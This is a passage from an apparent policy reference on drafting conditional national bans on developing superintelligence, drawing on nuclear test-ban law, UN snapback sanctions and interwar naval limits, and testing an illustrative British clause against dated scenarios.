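The nearest statutory model is the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 2 October 1992. It paused American nuclear tests, allowed a small number after the pause, and banned underground tests after 30 September 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) quotes the exception, under which the ban applies "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in which case "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted".

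Because the amendment names no state, a test by any country lifts the whole ban, immediately and permanently. It doesn't specify who must certify the test, set a standard of evidence or define a nuclear test.

In 1996, before the full American ban began, Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid proposed relaxing it. The White House objected, in a letter printed in the Congressional Record, that this carried "a genuine risk of delaying or derailing" the talks on a worldwide test ban. The American ban started on time and lasted less than two years. It ended automatically when India and then Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

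President Clinton still did not test. He had signed the test-ban treaty and wanted the Senate to approve it. The United States had already conducted 1,054 tests by its own count, and it was spending heavily on simulations and laboratory experiments to check its weapons without exploding them. A test in Nevada would not have harmed India or Pakistan, and Clinton imposed economic sanctions on them instead. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, but later presidents kept the moratorium as policy, even after North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017.

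The threat to resume testing therefore did little to deter the states that triggered it. The law did stop Britain, which tested its weapons in Nevada and had nowhere else to test. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, argues more broadly in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary* (2022) that the law prompted other countries to stop testing. But the Soviet Union had stopped in 1990 and France had suspended its tests in April 1992, before the American law, while China continued until July 1996.

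Suspending a ban on superintelligence would frighten a rival more than suspending a ban on nuclear tests, because the rival would lose from American competition. The suspension would also take effect much faster. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States would need 24 to 36 months to conduct a nuclear test after a president ordered one. An AI company that had kept its staff and chips could probably restart in weeks, so a mistaken suspension would be harder to correct.

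### Allegations that nobody has to certify

At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to test American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because other countries had testing programmes (Axios' *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs* (2025)). Defense Daily reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon said he expected tests of a weapon's other parts, without a nuclear explosion.

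That December, Congress re-enacted the 1992 exception in its annual defence bill, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Pentagon would now have authority to resume underground tests. But the current wording of the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* is the old one, including the 1996 date, and India had met the condition in 1998. Someone reading the Code today sees what looks like a ban and has to know the history of nuclear testing to see that it isn't one. A suspension clause should require a public notice when the ban lifts, for the same reason that a conditional ban needs one when it starts.

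The administration still tried to show that other states had tested. On 6 February 2026, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He also accused Russia of breaking its own moratorium. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests.

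The evidence available to outsiders doesn't settle the matter. The CTBTO, which monitors the test-ban treaty, has 307 certified facilities around the world. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a comment from a Japanese research institute, reports that the CTBTO's head said on 6 February that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day in question. On 17 February he reported two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500 tonnes of TNT at which the CTBTO can reliably identify a nuclear explosion, and said it could not tell what had caused them (CTBTO 2026).

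DiNanno says China hid the test by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches the rock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 estimate that decoupling in rock reduces the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-ton test would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation that picked up one of the signals, found features consistent with an explosion but also with an earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

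The treaty would let inspectors visit the site, but only once it is in force. In October 2026 Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, observed that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations (*The CTBT at 30*, 2026). The same month, Atwood and Winkie reported that Washington was pressing Beijing for visits to each other's nuclear sites (*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*, 2026). The United States has also been working on detection, and on 30 September the agency responsible for its warheads set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise a decoupled test (NNSA, 2026).

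American officials had voiced suspicions about Chinese and Russian nuclear testing since 2019, but Trump ordered tests more than three months before his administration made a specific public accusation against China, so the accusation looks like a later justification. President Putin has promised to answer any test in kind, and in September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry called American talk of preparing for tests a threat to the existing moratorium (РИА Новости's *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям* (2026)).

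Nevada congressman Steven Horsford's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would close several of the gaps in the 1992 exception. It defines an explosive test, and would let the United States respond to a foreign test with its own only after the president had given Congress 180 days' notice with reasons. Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution approving the test, with the votes of two thirds of all senators. These conditions would make the exception very hard to abuse, but they would also make the threat of a US test weak, because a foreign government could expect at least 34 senators to refuse.

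### How snapback works

A snapback is a suspension that restores the earlier legal position automatically unless someone acts to stop it. The best-known example is in Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme. The resolution ended earlier UN sanctions on Iran, and the United States and its allies wanted to be able to bring them back without asking Russia or China. The procedure has five steps:

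1. A participant in the deal that believes another is breaking it complains to a joint commission of the participants. This stage lasts up to 35 days unless they all agree to extend it.
2. If the complaint is still unresolved, the participant can notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". This starts a 30-day clock.
3. Any Council member may propose a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
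4. The Council votes before the 30 days are over. To pass, the resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which are Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States.
5. If it does not pass, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Under the Council's normal rules, Russia or China could have vetoed a proposal to bring the sanctions back. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, explain that Resolution 2231 instead has the Council vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief. Britain, France or the United States could then restore the sanctions with a single veto, and Russia and China could not prevent it. Some diplomats called this reversing the power of the veto.

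The complaining participant needs only to believe that a breach has occurred, and the Council votes on the sanctions without deciding whether Iran committed one.

### Who may invoke it

The resolution gives a "JCPOA participant State" the right to complain, where JCPOA stands for the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the deal's formal name. The United States left the deal in May 2018 but still notified the Council in August 2020 (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition*, 2026). In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, Washington argued that the resolution gave it a fixed right to start the procedure. It reasoned that leaving the deal, a non-binding political arrangement, could not change the rights in a binding resolution.

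This reading had some basis, because the resolution lists the United States by name among the participants and has no provision for one that leaves. But most other Council members answered that a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant. Successive Council presidents took no action, so the Council never voted. In September 2020 the United States declared that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government agreed. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

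Britain, France and Germany had a better claim, since they had stayed in the deal. They opened the complaints procedure in January 2020, after Iran abandoned the deal's limits in response to the American withdrawal, and the participants then extended it indefinitely. The three governments notified the Council on 28 August 2025, before the right to restore the sanctions was due to expire on 18 October. By then Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025).

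On 19 September the Council voted on keeping the sanctions lifted, with four members in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against, and Guyana and South Korea abstaining. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal for six months failed a week later. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) reported the sanctions' return that weekend, and a later United Nations briefing dates it to 27 September.

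Iran, Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions returned. In an August letter published by the United Nations (2025), Russia argued that the complaints procedure had to come first and that the Europeans had never properly started it. Iran added that the Europeans had forfeited their rights by breaking their own promises of economic benefits. The UN's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) records that the three objectors also considered the resolution to have expired on 18 October. The Europeans replied that they had followed the resolution's procedure exactly. As of December 2025, neither side had changed its position.

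The mechanism could defeat a veto, but it could not make Russia and China regard the sanctions as binding. Countries with linked bans could disagree in a similar way. If Britain lifted its ban because it believed China was cheating, and the United States disagreed, Washington might treat Britain as the country that had broken its promise. A clause should therefore require the government to present its evidence to the other named states before it lifts its ban. It should also allow a complaint only from a state whose own ban is still in force, which would have settled the American case in 2020.

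A reversed vote would make a national ban easier to end. In the Security Council, it made sanctions easier to restore by preventing Iran's friends from protecting Iran. In a national parliament, the vote would be on whether to keep the ban, so companies that wanted to resume work would only need to stop that vote from passing.

### Raising a limit instead of abolishing it

Britain, France and the United States limited new battleships to 35,000 tons in the London Naval Treaty of March 1936. Japan had walked out of the negotiations. Article 25, known as the escalator clause, allowed a party to exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did so, but the party first had to notify and consult the other parties.

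By early 1938 there were reports, but no proof, that Japan was building larger ships. Navy General Board, a naval history blog, explains that an open accusation needed solid evidence, and that the escalator clause let the democracies guard against the possibility that the reports were true. In February the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it would keep to 35,000 tons, and it refused. *NAVY STRENGTH*, a New Zealand newspaper report from that April, gives the Japanese navy's explanation that secrecy was "indispensable to a country with inferior naval strength".

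The United States and Britain treated Japan's refusal as enough to invoke the clause. France at first said it would do so only if another European power exceeded the limit. After three months of talks, all three signed a protocol on 30 June that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the maximum gun calibre at 16 inches (Hansard (1938)). They were right to suspect Japan, which had begun building the Yamato in November 1937, but they underestimated the ship, which displaced about 64,000 tons and had 18-inch guns.

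Two features of this episode would be useful in an AI law. The three powers relied on a refusal to answer, which anyone could verify, instead of on secret intelligence. They also relaxed one limit by less than a third and kept the rest of the treaty, so a mistake would have done them little harm. However, a state may have an innocent reason for secrecy. A country that was behind in AI could refuse inspections for the reason Japan gave while obeying its ban.

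Russia's moratorium on intermediate-range missiles had far fewer rules. A 1987 treaty had banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States withdrew in August 2019 because, in DiNanno's account, Russian violations had put it at an intolerable disadvantage. Putin then promised that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the missile at the centre of the dispute.

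On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, citing American launchers sent to the Philippines and Australia. Russia had already fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. The moratorium had no agreed text, inspections or waiting period, and Moscow alone decided whether its condition still held. Such a promise barely constrains the government making it, which can end it at any time and blame somebody else.

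### How many alarms would be false

Even an honest government can suspend a ban by mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a rival breaks its ban. Monitoring detects 90% of real breaches, but in a year when the rival complies it still raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Over 100 such years, the expected results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival breaks its ban | 9 | 1 | 10 |
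| Rival complies | 4.5 | 85.5 | 90 |
| Total | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

One in three alarms is false (4.5 of 13.5), even though the monitoring is fairly accurate, because the rival complies in nine times as many years as it breaks the ban.

The better the ban works, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If the chance of a breach falls to 2% a year, we would expect 1.8 true alarms and 4.9 false ones over 100 years, so 73% of alarms would be false. The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of countries. If three countries all comply and each watches the other two, there are six chances of a mistake every year. If these are independent, at least one country will wrongly accuse another in about 26% of years. With automatic suspension, a single false accusation could end all three bans.

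In the first two-country game, both countries score 3 if both halt and 1 if both race, and a country that halts alone scores 0. If a country lifts its ban after an alarm, it should expect to score about 1, because even an innocent rival would soon lift its own. If it keeps the ban, it has a one-third chance of scoring 3 and a two-thirds chance of scoring 0, which also averages 1. With these scores, the alarm gives the country no reason to prefer either choice.

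Evidence from an inspection would change that. Suppose the inspection confirms 90% of real breaches and 10% of false alarms, and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the original monitoring. Then 8.1 true alarms and 0.45 false ones remain, so only about 5% are false. Keeping the ban after a confirmation would score about 0.16 on average, so the country should lift it. But requiring confirmation would miss more cheating, because the two stages together detect 81% of breaches instead of 90%.

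If superintelligence would destroy everyone, as in the second game, no evidence that another state has broken the ban justifies building it in response. Lifting the ban would add a second laboratory that could cause the disaster if the alarm were true, and might start a race if it were false. To respond to cheating, a government that holds this view should instead look to trade restrictions, sanctions or the limits on computing power.

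### Automatic, discretionary and graded suspension

| | Automatic | Discretionary | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | A breach lifts the whole ban | A government or legislature may lift the ban | The law relaxes limits in stages |
| Example | The 1992 American test ban | Russia's missile moratorium | The 1936 escalator clause |
| Deterrence | Strongest, if the rival fears competition | Weak, if the rival expects hesitation | Moderate, but easier to believe |
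| False alarms | One mistake ends the ban | Officials can wait for more evidence | A mistake costs less and is easier to reverse |
| Ease of abuse | Depends on who decides that a breach has occurred | High | Lower, if the last stage needs more evidence |

Automatic suspension deters a rival best because the rival cannot hope to talk the government out of it. But someone must still establish that the triggering event happened. The 1992 exception worked without a certifier in 1998 because India announced its tests. It would have worked badly for the alleged Chinese test, because the accusing government held the evidence and had an interest in what was decided.

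Discretion over when to suspend the ban helps an honest government to wait, but it also lets a dishonest one abandon the ban without good cause. In 2017, for example, Trump refused to certify the Iran deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. A rival also has reason to doubt that a cautious government would ever suspend the ban, and so may be more willing to cheat.

The main objection to graded suspension is that it may be too slow. A battleship takes years to build, so a navy has time to match a rival's larger ship with one of its own. If a laboratory finished a superintelligence while other states were still relaxing their limits, it would have won the race, or lost control of the system, before the last stage of suspension took effect.

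### Why AI needs different evidence

A large nuclear explosion is impossible to hide because it shakes the ground. Prohibited AI training would be harder to detect, because it uses electricity and gives off heat just as running a chatbot in the same building does, and a permitted project may differ from a prohibited one only in its software. Training methods also keep improving, so a data centre that looked harmless one year could be capable of prohibited training the next. Monitors would have to rely mostly on chip records, power use, intercepted messages and whistle-blowers.

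They would therefore miss more breaches and probably raise more false alarms. Suppose monitoring detected only half of real breaches and raised a false alarm in 10% of honest years. With the same 10% risk of a breach each year, 100 years would bring 5 true alarms and 9 false ones, so almost two thirds of alarms would be wrong. This makes fully automatic suspension a poor choice for AI unless the trigger is something easier to observe.

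A refusal to admit inspectors is one such trigger, but only if the states have agreed in advance which sites inspectors may visit and how the host can protect its secrets. Otherwise a government could demand access to a rival's military laboratories, expecting a refusal, and use that refusal as an excuse to leave the ban. Hosts could reasonably hide software unrelated to the inspection, for example, as long as inspectors could still check how the chips were being used.

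The delay also has to be shorter than for nuclear weapons. Iran's breaches went on for more than six years before the sanctions returned, and even the fastest route through the procedure takes about 65 days, more than a third of the roughly six-month lead over China that MIRI estimates for the United States. A country can shorten the wait without lifting the ban by keeping staff, chips and security plans ready for a restart. But those preparations would look to a rival like a plan to cheat, so they should be open to inspection too.

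When a private company breaks a ban, the certifier should ask whether the government took part, or knew and failed to act. If a company in Shenzhen secretly broke a Chinese ban and the authorities shut it down, China would have enforced its law. A clause that counted the company's crime as China's breach would give Beijing a reason to hide the case.

In a British Act where section 1 is the ban and Part 2 limits computing power, a graded clause could read:

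> (1) If the Panel finds that a named state is probably breaking its prohibition, or has refused an agreed inspection for 14 days, it must send its reasons to every named state and publish as much of them as is safe.
>
> (2) Part 2 ceases to apply 30 days later, unless the Panel finds that the state has answered its concerns. It applies again 30 days after the Panel finds that the breach or refusal has ended.
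>
> (3) Section 1 ceases to apply only if the Panel confirms that the state is breaking its prohibition and both Houses of Parliament then vote to suspend the section. A suspension lasts for up to six months, and both Houses may renew it.
>
> (4) A state does not break its prohibition merely because a person there commits an offence that the state is taking effective steps to stop.
>
> (5) A suspension does not excuse an offence committed before it began.

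Subsection (2) takes effect automatically, so a rival that cheated or shut out inspectors would face more competition within weeks, even if British ministers hesitated. The subsection would not make superintelligence legal, and Part 2 would come back into force if the alarm turned out to be false. Subsection (3) sets a higher standard for the step that could do the most damage. A parliament that believed superintelligence would destroy its builder could leave subsection (3) out. A parliament whose greatest fear was losing a race could let section 1 lapse as soon as the Panel confirmed a breach. It would have to accept that about one suspension in twenty might be a mistake, if the Panel's inspections were as accurate as those in the example.

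## Testing a draft clause against scenarios

A drafter can find many of the faults in a conditional ban by giving each step a date and asking what happens if a government, an expert panel or a laboratory behaves badly. The example here is for Britain, which has its own frontier AI developers, including Google DeepMind in London.

### An illustrative clause

In this imagined Act, section 1 bans developing superintelligence and binds the government as well as companies. Part 2 limits the computing power that developers may use. Part 3 creates a register of large computing facilities, a duty to report training runs, a team of inspectors and the expert Panel.

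> *Illustrative clause, written for this reference*
>
> (1) This section and Part 3 come into force on the day this Act is passed.
>
> (2) Section 1 and Part 2 come into force 60 days after the day the Secretary of State publishes notice that the United States and China have each enacted an equivalent measure.
>
> (3) A measure is equivalent if it is published and binding, whatever its legal form, and—
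>
> (a) prohibits everyone in the state, including its government, from developing a system that could escape the control of its authorities,
>
> (b) has inspectors and penalties capable of enforcing that prohibition, and
>
> (c) is in force, or waiting only for this Act or the other state's measure.
>
> (4) The Panel must report publicly on a measure within 60 days after its publication.
>
> (5) Within 30 days after the Panel reports that each state's measure is equivalent, the Secretary of State must publish the notice or a refusal with reasons. If the Secretary of State publishes neither, section 1 and Part 2 come into force 90 days after the report.
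>
> (6) Section 1 and Part 2 expire two years after this Act is passed, unless the Panel has reported that each state's measure is equivalent or the House of Commons has extended the period, by up to a year at a time.
>
> (7) If the Panel reports that either state is probably breaking its measure, Part 2 ceases to apply 30 days later and applies again once the Panel withdraws the report.
>
> (8) If the Panel confirms the breach, both Houses may suspend section 1 for up to six months at a time.

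### Why the clause takes this form

**Named states.** The ban takes effect only after both the United States and China have acted. The clause names them instead of requiring a share of world computing power, because the United States could meet that requirement without China. It uses the word "each" because the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), a guide to drafting US House bills, recommends the singular. The guide explains that a rule that "drivers may not run red lights" leaves room to argue that one driver running one light does not violate it. A clause that took effect once "the named states" had acted could lead to a similar argument.

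**Equivalence.** Subsection (3) tests foreign laws only for a core prohibition. Under the rejected alternative of comparing whole Acts, the British and American bills of 2026 would not have satisfied each other. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a wider core prohibition. It bans any activity that would "materially advance toward ASI" because nobody knows when further progress would produce a superintelligence. This wider ban is safer, but it would give a reluctant certifier more to dispute.

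**Certifier and deadline.** The clause avoids the open-ended wording in the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting Guidance* (2024), under which an Act starts "on such day as" a minister "may by regulations appoint". It is closer to the Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting Direction No. 1.3* (2022). Under that direction, a law whose start depends on an outside event, such as a treaty, should generally start or lapse automatically if the government doesn't act within a set time after the event.

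**Notice.** The Australian office discourages tying a law's start to an event readers can't easily trace, and suggests a formal announcement where this is unavoidable. The draft therefore counts its 60 days from a British notice instead of starting the ban on the day the second foreign measure appeared. The phrase "beginning with" comes from the British guidance, which warns that "from" and "after" can leave doubt about whether the first day counts.

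Part 3 starts at once because, if the whole Act started on the same date, there would be no inspectors on the first day of the ban.

**Long-stop date.** If the ban has not started within two years, it expires unless MPs extend the wait. The rejected alternative, a ban that starts on that date regardless, would give a rival a reason to hold out. The Australian office has no standard wording for a law that starts without its uncertain event happening, because it found it "hard to think of an example" where anyone would want that. A parliament convinced that superintelligence would destroy its builder would want such a law.

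Under the draft clause, limits on computing power lift and return automatically, but suspending the ban itself takes a vote. The rejected alternative was modelled on the American nuclear test ban of 1992, which a single foreign test lifted for good. Sanders's proposed data centre moratorium would be harder to end than either, because it would last until a new law expressly terminated it.

In an American version, Congress would have to act by joint resolution where the British clause uses a vote of the Commons. The drafter would also have to state the delayed start expressly, or the ban would take effect on enactment.

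### The timeline

Suppose Parliament passes the Act on 1 July 2027, and the other two states act the following year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | The Act passes and Part 3 starts |
| 1 March 2028 | The United States enacts a ban that waits only for Britain and China |
| 1 June 2028 | China publishes its ban |
| 31 July 2028 | Last day for the Panel to report on China's ban |
| 30 August 2028 | Last day for the minister to publish a notice or a refusal |
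| 29 October 2028 | The British ban is in force |
| 30 June 2029 | The ban would have expired on this day if the Panel had not found both measures equivalent |

If everybody uses all the time allowed, the ban starts 150 days after China acts.

### A named state acts by administrative rule

China's ban of 1 June 2028 is a notice issued by several agencies. It counts under the clause if it meets the tests in subsection (3), because the clause does not require a particular legal form.

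The first difficulty is that agencies may publish a ban in pieces. If the prohibition appears in June and the penalties in August, the Panel could report in July that the measure isn't equivalent, and the clause doesn't clearly require it to review the measure again. The drafter should treat all of a state's published rules as one measure and restart the Panel's 60 days whenever the state publishes another.

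The second problem is that an agency can withdraw a rule as easily as it issued it. Subsection (7) applies only to a state that is "breaking its measure", and a government that openly repeals its ban is not breaking it. As drafted, Britain would have to keep its own ban until Parliament passed another Act. The fix is to count repeal as a confirmed breach under both subsections (7) and (8).

### One named state refuses

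If China publishes nothing, section 1 and Part 2 do not start, and they expire at the end of 30 June 2029 unless the Commons has voted for more time. Part 3 continues, so Britain keeps its register and its inspectors. The clause has then served its main purpose, which was to prevent Britain from halting alone.

It works less well if China changes its mind late. Suppose China publishes an equivalent ban on 15 May 2029. The Panel has until 14 July to report, but the British ban expires two weeks earlier, even though both named states have acted. Postponing the expiry while the Panel considers a measure published before the deadline would fix this.

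MPs also have too few options. They can extend the wait or let the ban lapse, but they would need a new Act to go ahead with the United States alone. A drafter could let the Commons start the ban once either the United States or China has acted. This would weaken the offer to China less than an automatic start would, because China could not count on the vote. The American law would need the same option, or its ban would still be waiting for China, leaving Britain to halt alone.

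### A state enacts a ban but may be training in secret

On 15 July 2028, British intelligence suspects that a hidden Chinese data centre is still training a prohibited system. The Panel must report by 31 July. Under subsection (3), it assesses whether the Chinese law is binding and enforceable, not whether China is obeying it. The Panel therefore reports that the measure is equivalent, and the British ban starts on 29 October. If the Panel then reports a probable breach on 1 November, the limits on computing power lift on 1 December.

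The weakness is that Britain has to start a ban while it suspects its rival of cheating, and a minister would be tempted to invent another reason to refuse. But letting suspicion alone block the start would be worse, because monitoring AI is likely to produce many false alarms, and repeated allegations could delay the law for years.

A better repair is to let the Panel request an inspection during the 60 days before the start. If the suspected state refused, the start would pause for up to 60 more days. This needs an inspection agreement with China, and none exists. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, urged a deal on "basic inspections and safety standards" during Xi Jinping's visit in September, Roll Call reports.

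### The certifier does not want the ban to start

If the minister publishes no notice after the Panel's report of 31 July 2028, the ban starts on 29 October. That is the same day it would start if he published the notice at the last moment, so he gains no extra time by staying silent.

He can block the ban more effectively by refusing. On 30 August he publishes a decision that China's inspectors are not good enough. The ban cannot start, and it no longer expires either, because the Panel has already reported. It stays on hold until a court overturns the decision, which could take many months. Making a refusal lapse after 30 days unless the Commons approves it would fix this. A government with a majority could still win the vote, but its MPs would have to defend the decision in public.

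The minister could also have acted much earlier, by never appointing the Panel. A Panel with no members cannot carry out its 60-day duty. The Act should name people outside government, such as the presidents of the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, to fill any seat left empty for 30 days. It should also require the minister to give the Panel enough staff and money to do its work.

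### An accusation proves false

On 10 January 2029, ten weeks after the ban takes effect, the Panel reports that China is probably breaking its own ban. The limits in Part 2 lift on 9 February. Inspectors then visit the site and find an ordinary commercial data centre. The Panel withdraws its report on 20 March, and the limits return after a gap of 39 days. Section 1 applies throughout, so building a superintelligence remains illegal during the gap.

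A developer could still finish a large training run in 39 days and keep the resulting model. China may also have lifted its own limits in response, and its law might not restore them automatically. The clause doesn't cover a run that is half finished on 20 March. It needs what the British Office of the Parliamentary Counsel calls a "transitional provision", a rule for events that span an old regime and a new one.

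The simplest fix is to raise the limits while an accusation is unresolved instead of removing them, as the naval powers did with battleships in 1938. Developers who used the extra allowance would have to pause when the normal limits returned, and lock away any model trained above them. The preservation notices in ControlAI's draft, which can forbid a company to delete or alter specified data and systems, would help enforce this.

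### AI capabilities jump while the law is waiting

Suppose instead that China has not acted by 1 February 2029, when a London laboratory reports a training run that the Panel thinks is close to the prohibited level. Part 3 gives the government early warning but no power to stop the run. Even if China published a ban that day, the British one might not take effect until 1 July.

That 150-day delay would use up most of the six-month American lead estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The full two-year wait is four times that lead. A U.S. Senate bill on evaluating advanced AI is no quicker, since it would give the responsible secretary 360 days just to recommend a permanent system of oversight.

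Training costs are another measure of the pace. In Leahy and Alfour's example, the cost of matching GPT-2, which dates from 2019, fell by a factor of almost 600 in seven years, or about 2.5 a year. If the same rate applied to the largest models, which is uncertain, a run that cost $1 billion when Parliament passed the Act would cost about $160 million when the two years ended. Many more companies and governments could then afford it, including some outside the two named states.

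Bills already have trouble keeping up with AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, the day Sanders announced his bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human reasoning. The sponsors introduced the bill 20 days later. In February, Lord Leong told peers that some experts expect AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). A single one-year extension would delay the British law until the middle of that year.

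Several repairs are possible, and a drafter could use them together:

- **A temporary stop.** Under clause 29 of ControlAI's draft, a minister may order a developer to stop an activity if a dangerous skill in its system is approaching a level that threatens national security, even if the developer has broken no rule. The order lasts up to six months and the minister can renew it. A conditional ban could include this power from the first day. Clause 29 does not expressly bind the Crown, so a drafter should add that to make sure it covers military laboratories.
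- **An early vote.** A warning from the Panel could oblige the Commons to vote within 14 days on starting section 1 without waiting for other states. This weakens the offer to a rival, which might hope that Britain would halt first.
- **A shorter procedure.** The Panel could study foreign drafts before they become law. Ten days for its report, ten for the minister and 30 for notice would cut the delay from 150 days to 50.
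- **A ban on running the system.** Section 1 forbids only development, so a laboratory that finished before the start could carry on using what it had built. The ban should also cover operation, and the Act should say what happens to a finished system. In the summary by Sanders and Casar, the new agency would supervise its destruction.

### A clause that fails early

The following clause is deliberately bad, although most of its phrases are ordinary ones:

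> This Act comes into force on such day as the Secretary of State may appoint by regulations, having regard to whether other leading AI nations have comparable laws in force. The Secretary of State may suspend this Act if any such nation fails to comply.

| Scenario | What happens | When the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative rule | The minister can say that the rule is not a "law", or that it is not "in force" because it is waiting for Britain | 1 June 2028 |
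| Refusal | The minister can always find another "leading AI nation" that has not acted, and the Act never expires | 1 July 2027 |
| Secret training | Britain has no inspectors or Panel to test the suspicion | 1 July 2027 |
| Unwilling certifier | "May" lets the minister do nothing | 1 July 2027 |
| False accusation | The minister can suspend the whole Act on his own view, including the inspectors who could clear the accused state, and nothing brings it back | 10 January 2029, if the Act has started by then |
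| Capability jump | No laboratory has to report its training runs, so the government may learn of the jump from a press release | 1 July 2027 |

Four of the six faults are present on the day the Act passes. A drafter can find them by trying to write a timeline for the clause, because the timeline will have no date after Royal Assent. The opening words also go against the British guidance, under which a clause of this kind should state when the Act does come into force.

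Following a draft step by step also catches simpler mistakes. Clause 20 of ControlAI's published draft sets the fine for an offence under clause 13(7), but 13(7) requires the minister to review an assessment. The offence, ignoring the required precautions against dangerous skills, is in 13(9). A developer's lawyers would point to the error, though a court might correct it.

### Ten questions for any conditional ban

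1. Which states can keep the ban from starting by doing nothing, including any that the text does not name?
2. If every named state copied the clause word for word, would any of the bans start?
3. Would the country's own ban pass the test it sets for others?
4. Who decides that the condition has been met, who appoints them, and what happens if they do nothing?
5. How many days could pass between the last state's action and the first day of the ban, and what could a laboratory finish in that time?
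6. Which provisions start at once, and could inspectors enforce the ban on its first day?
7. What happens on the long-stop date, and does it still work if a state acts just before it?
8. Can an engineer find out from an official notice at home when her work becomes a crime?
9. What evidence suspends the ban, how much of it lifts, and what brings it back?
10. If a laboratory nears the prohibited level while the law is waiting, who can stop it, and how quickly?
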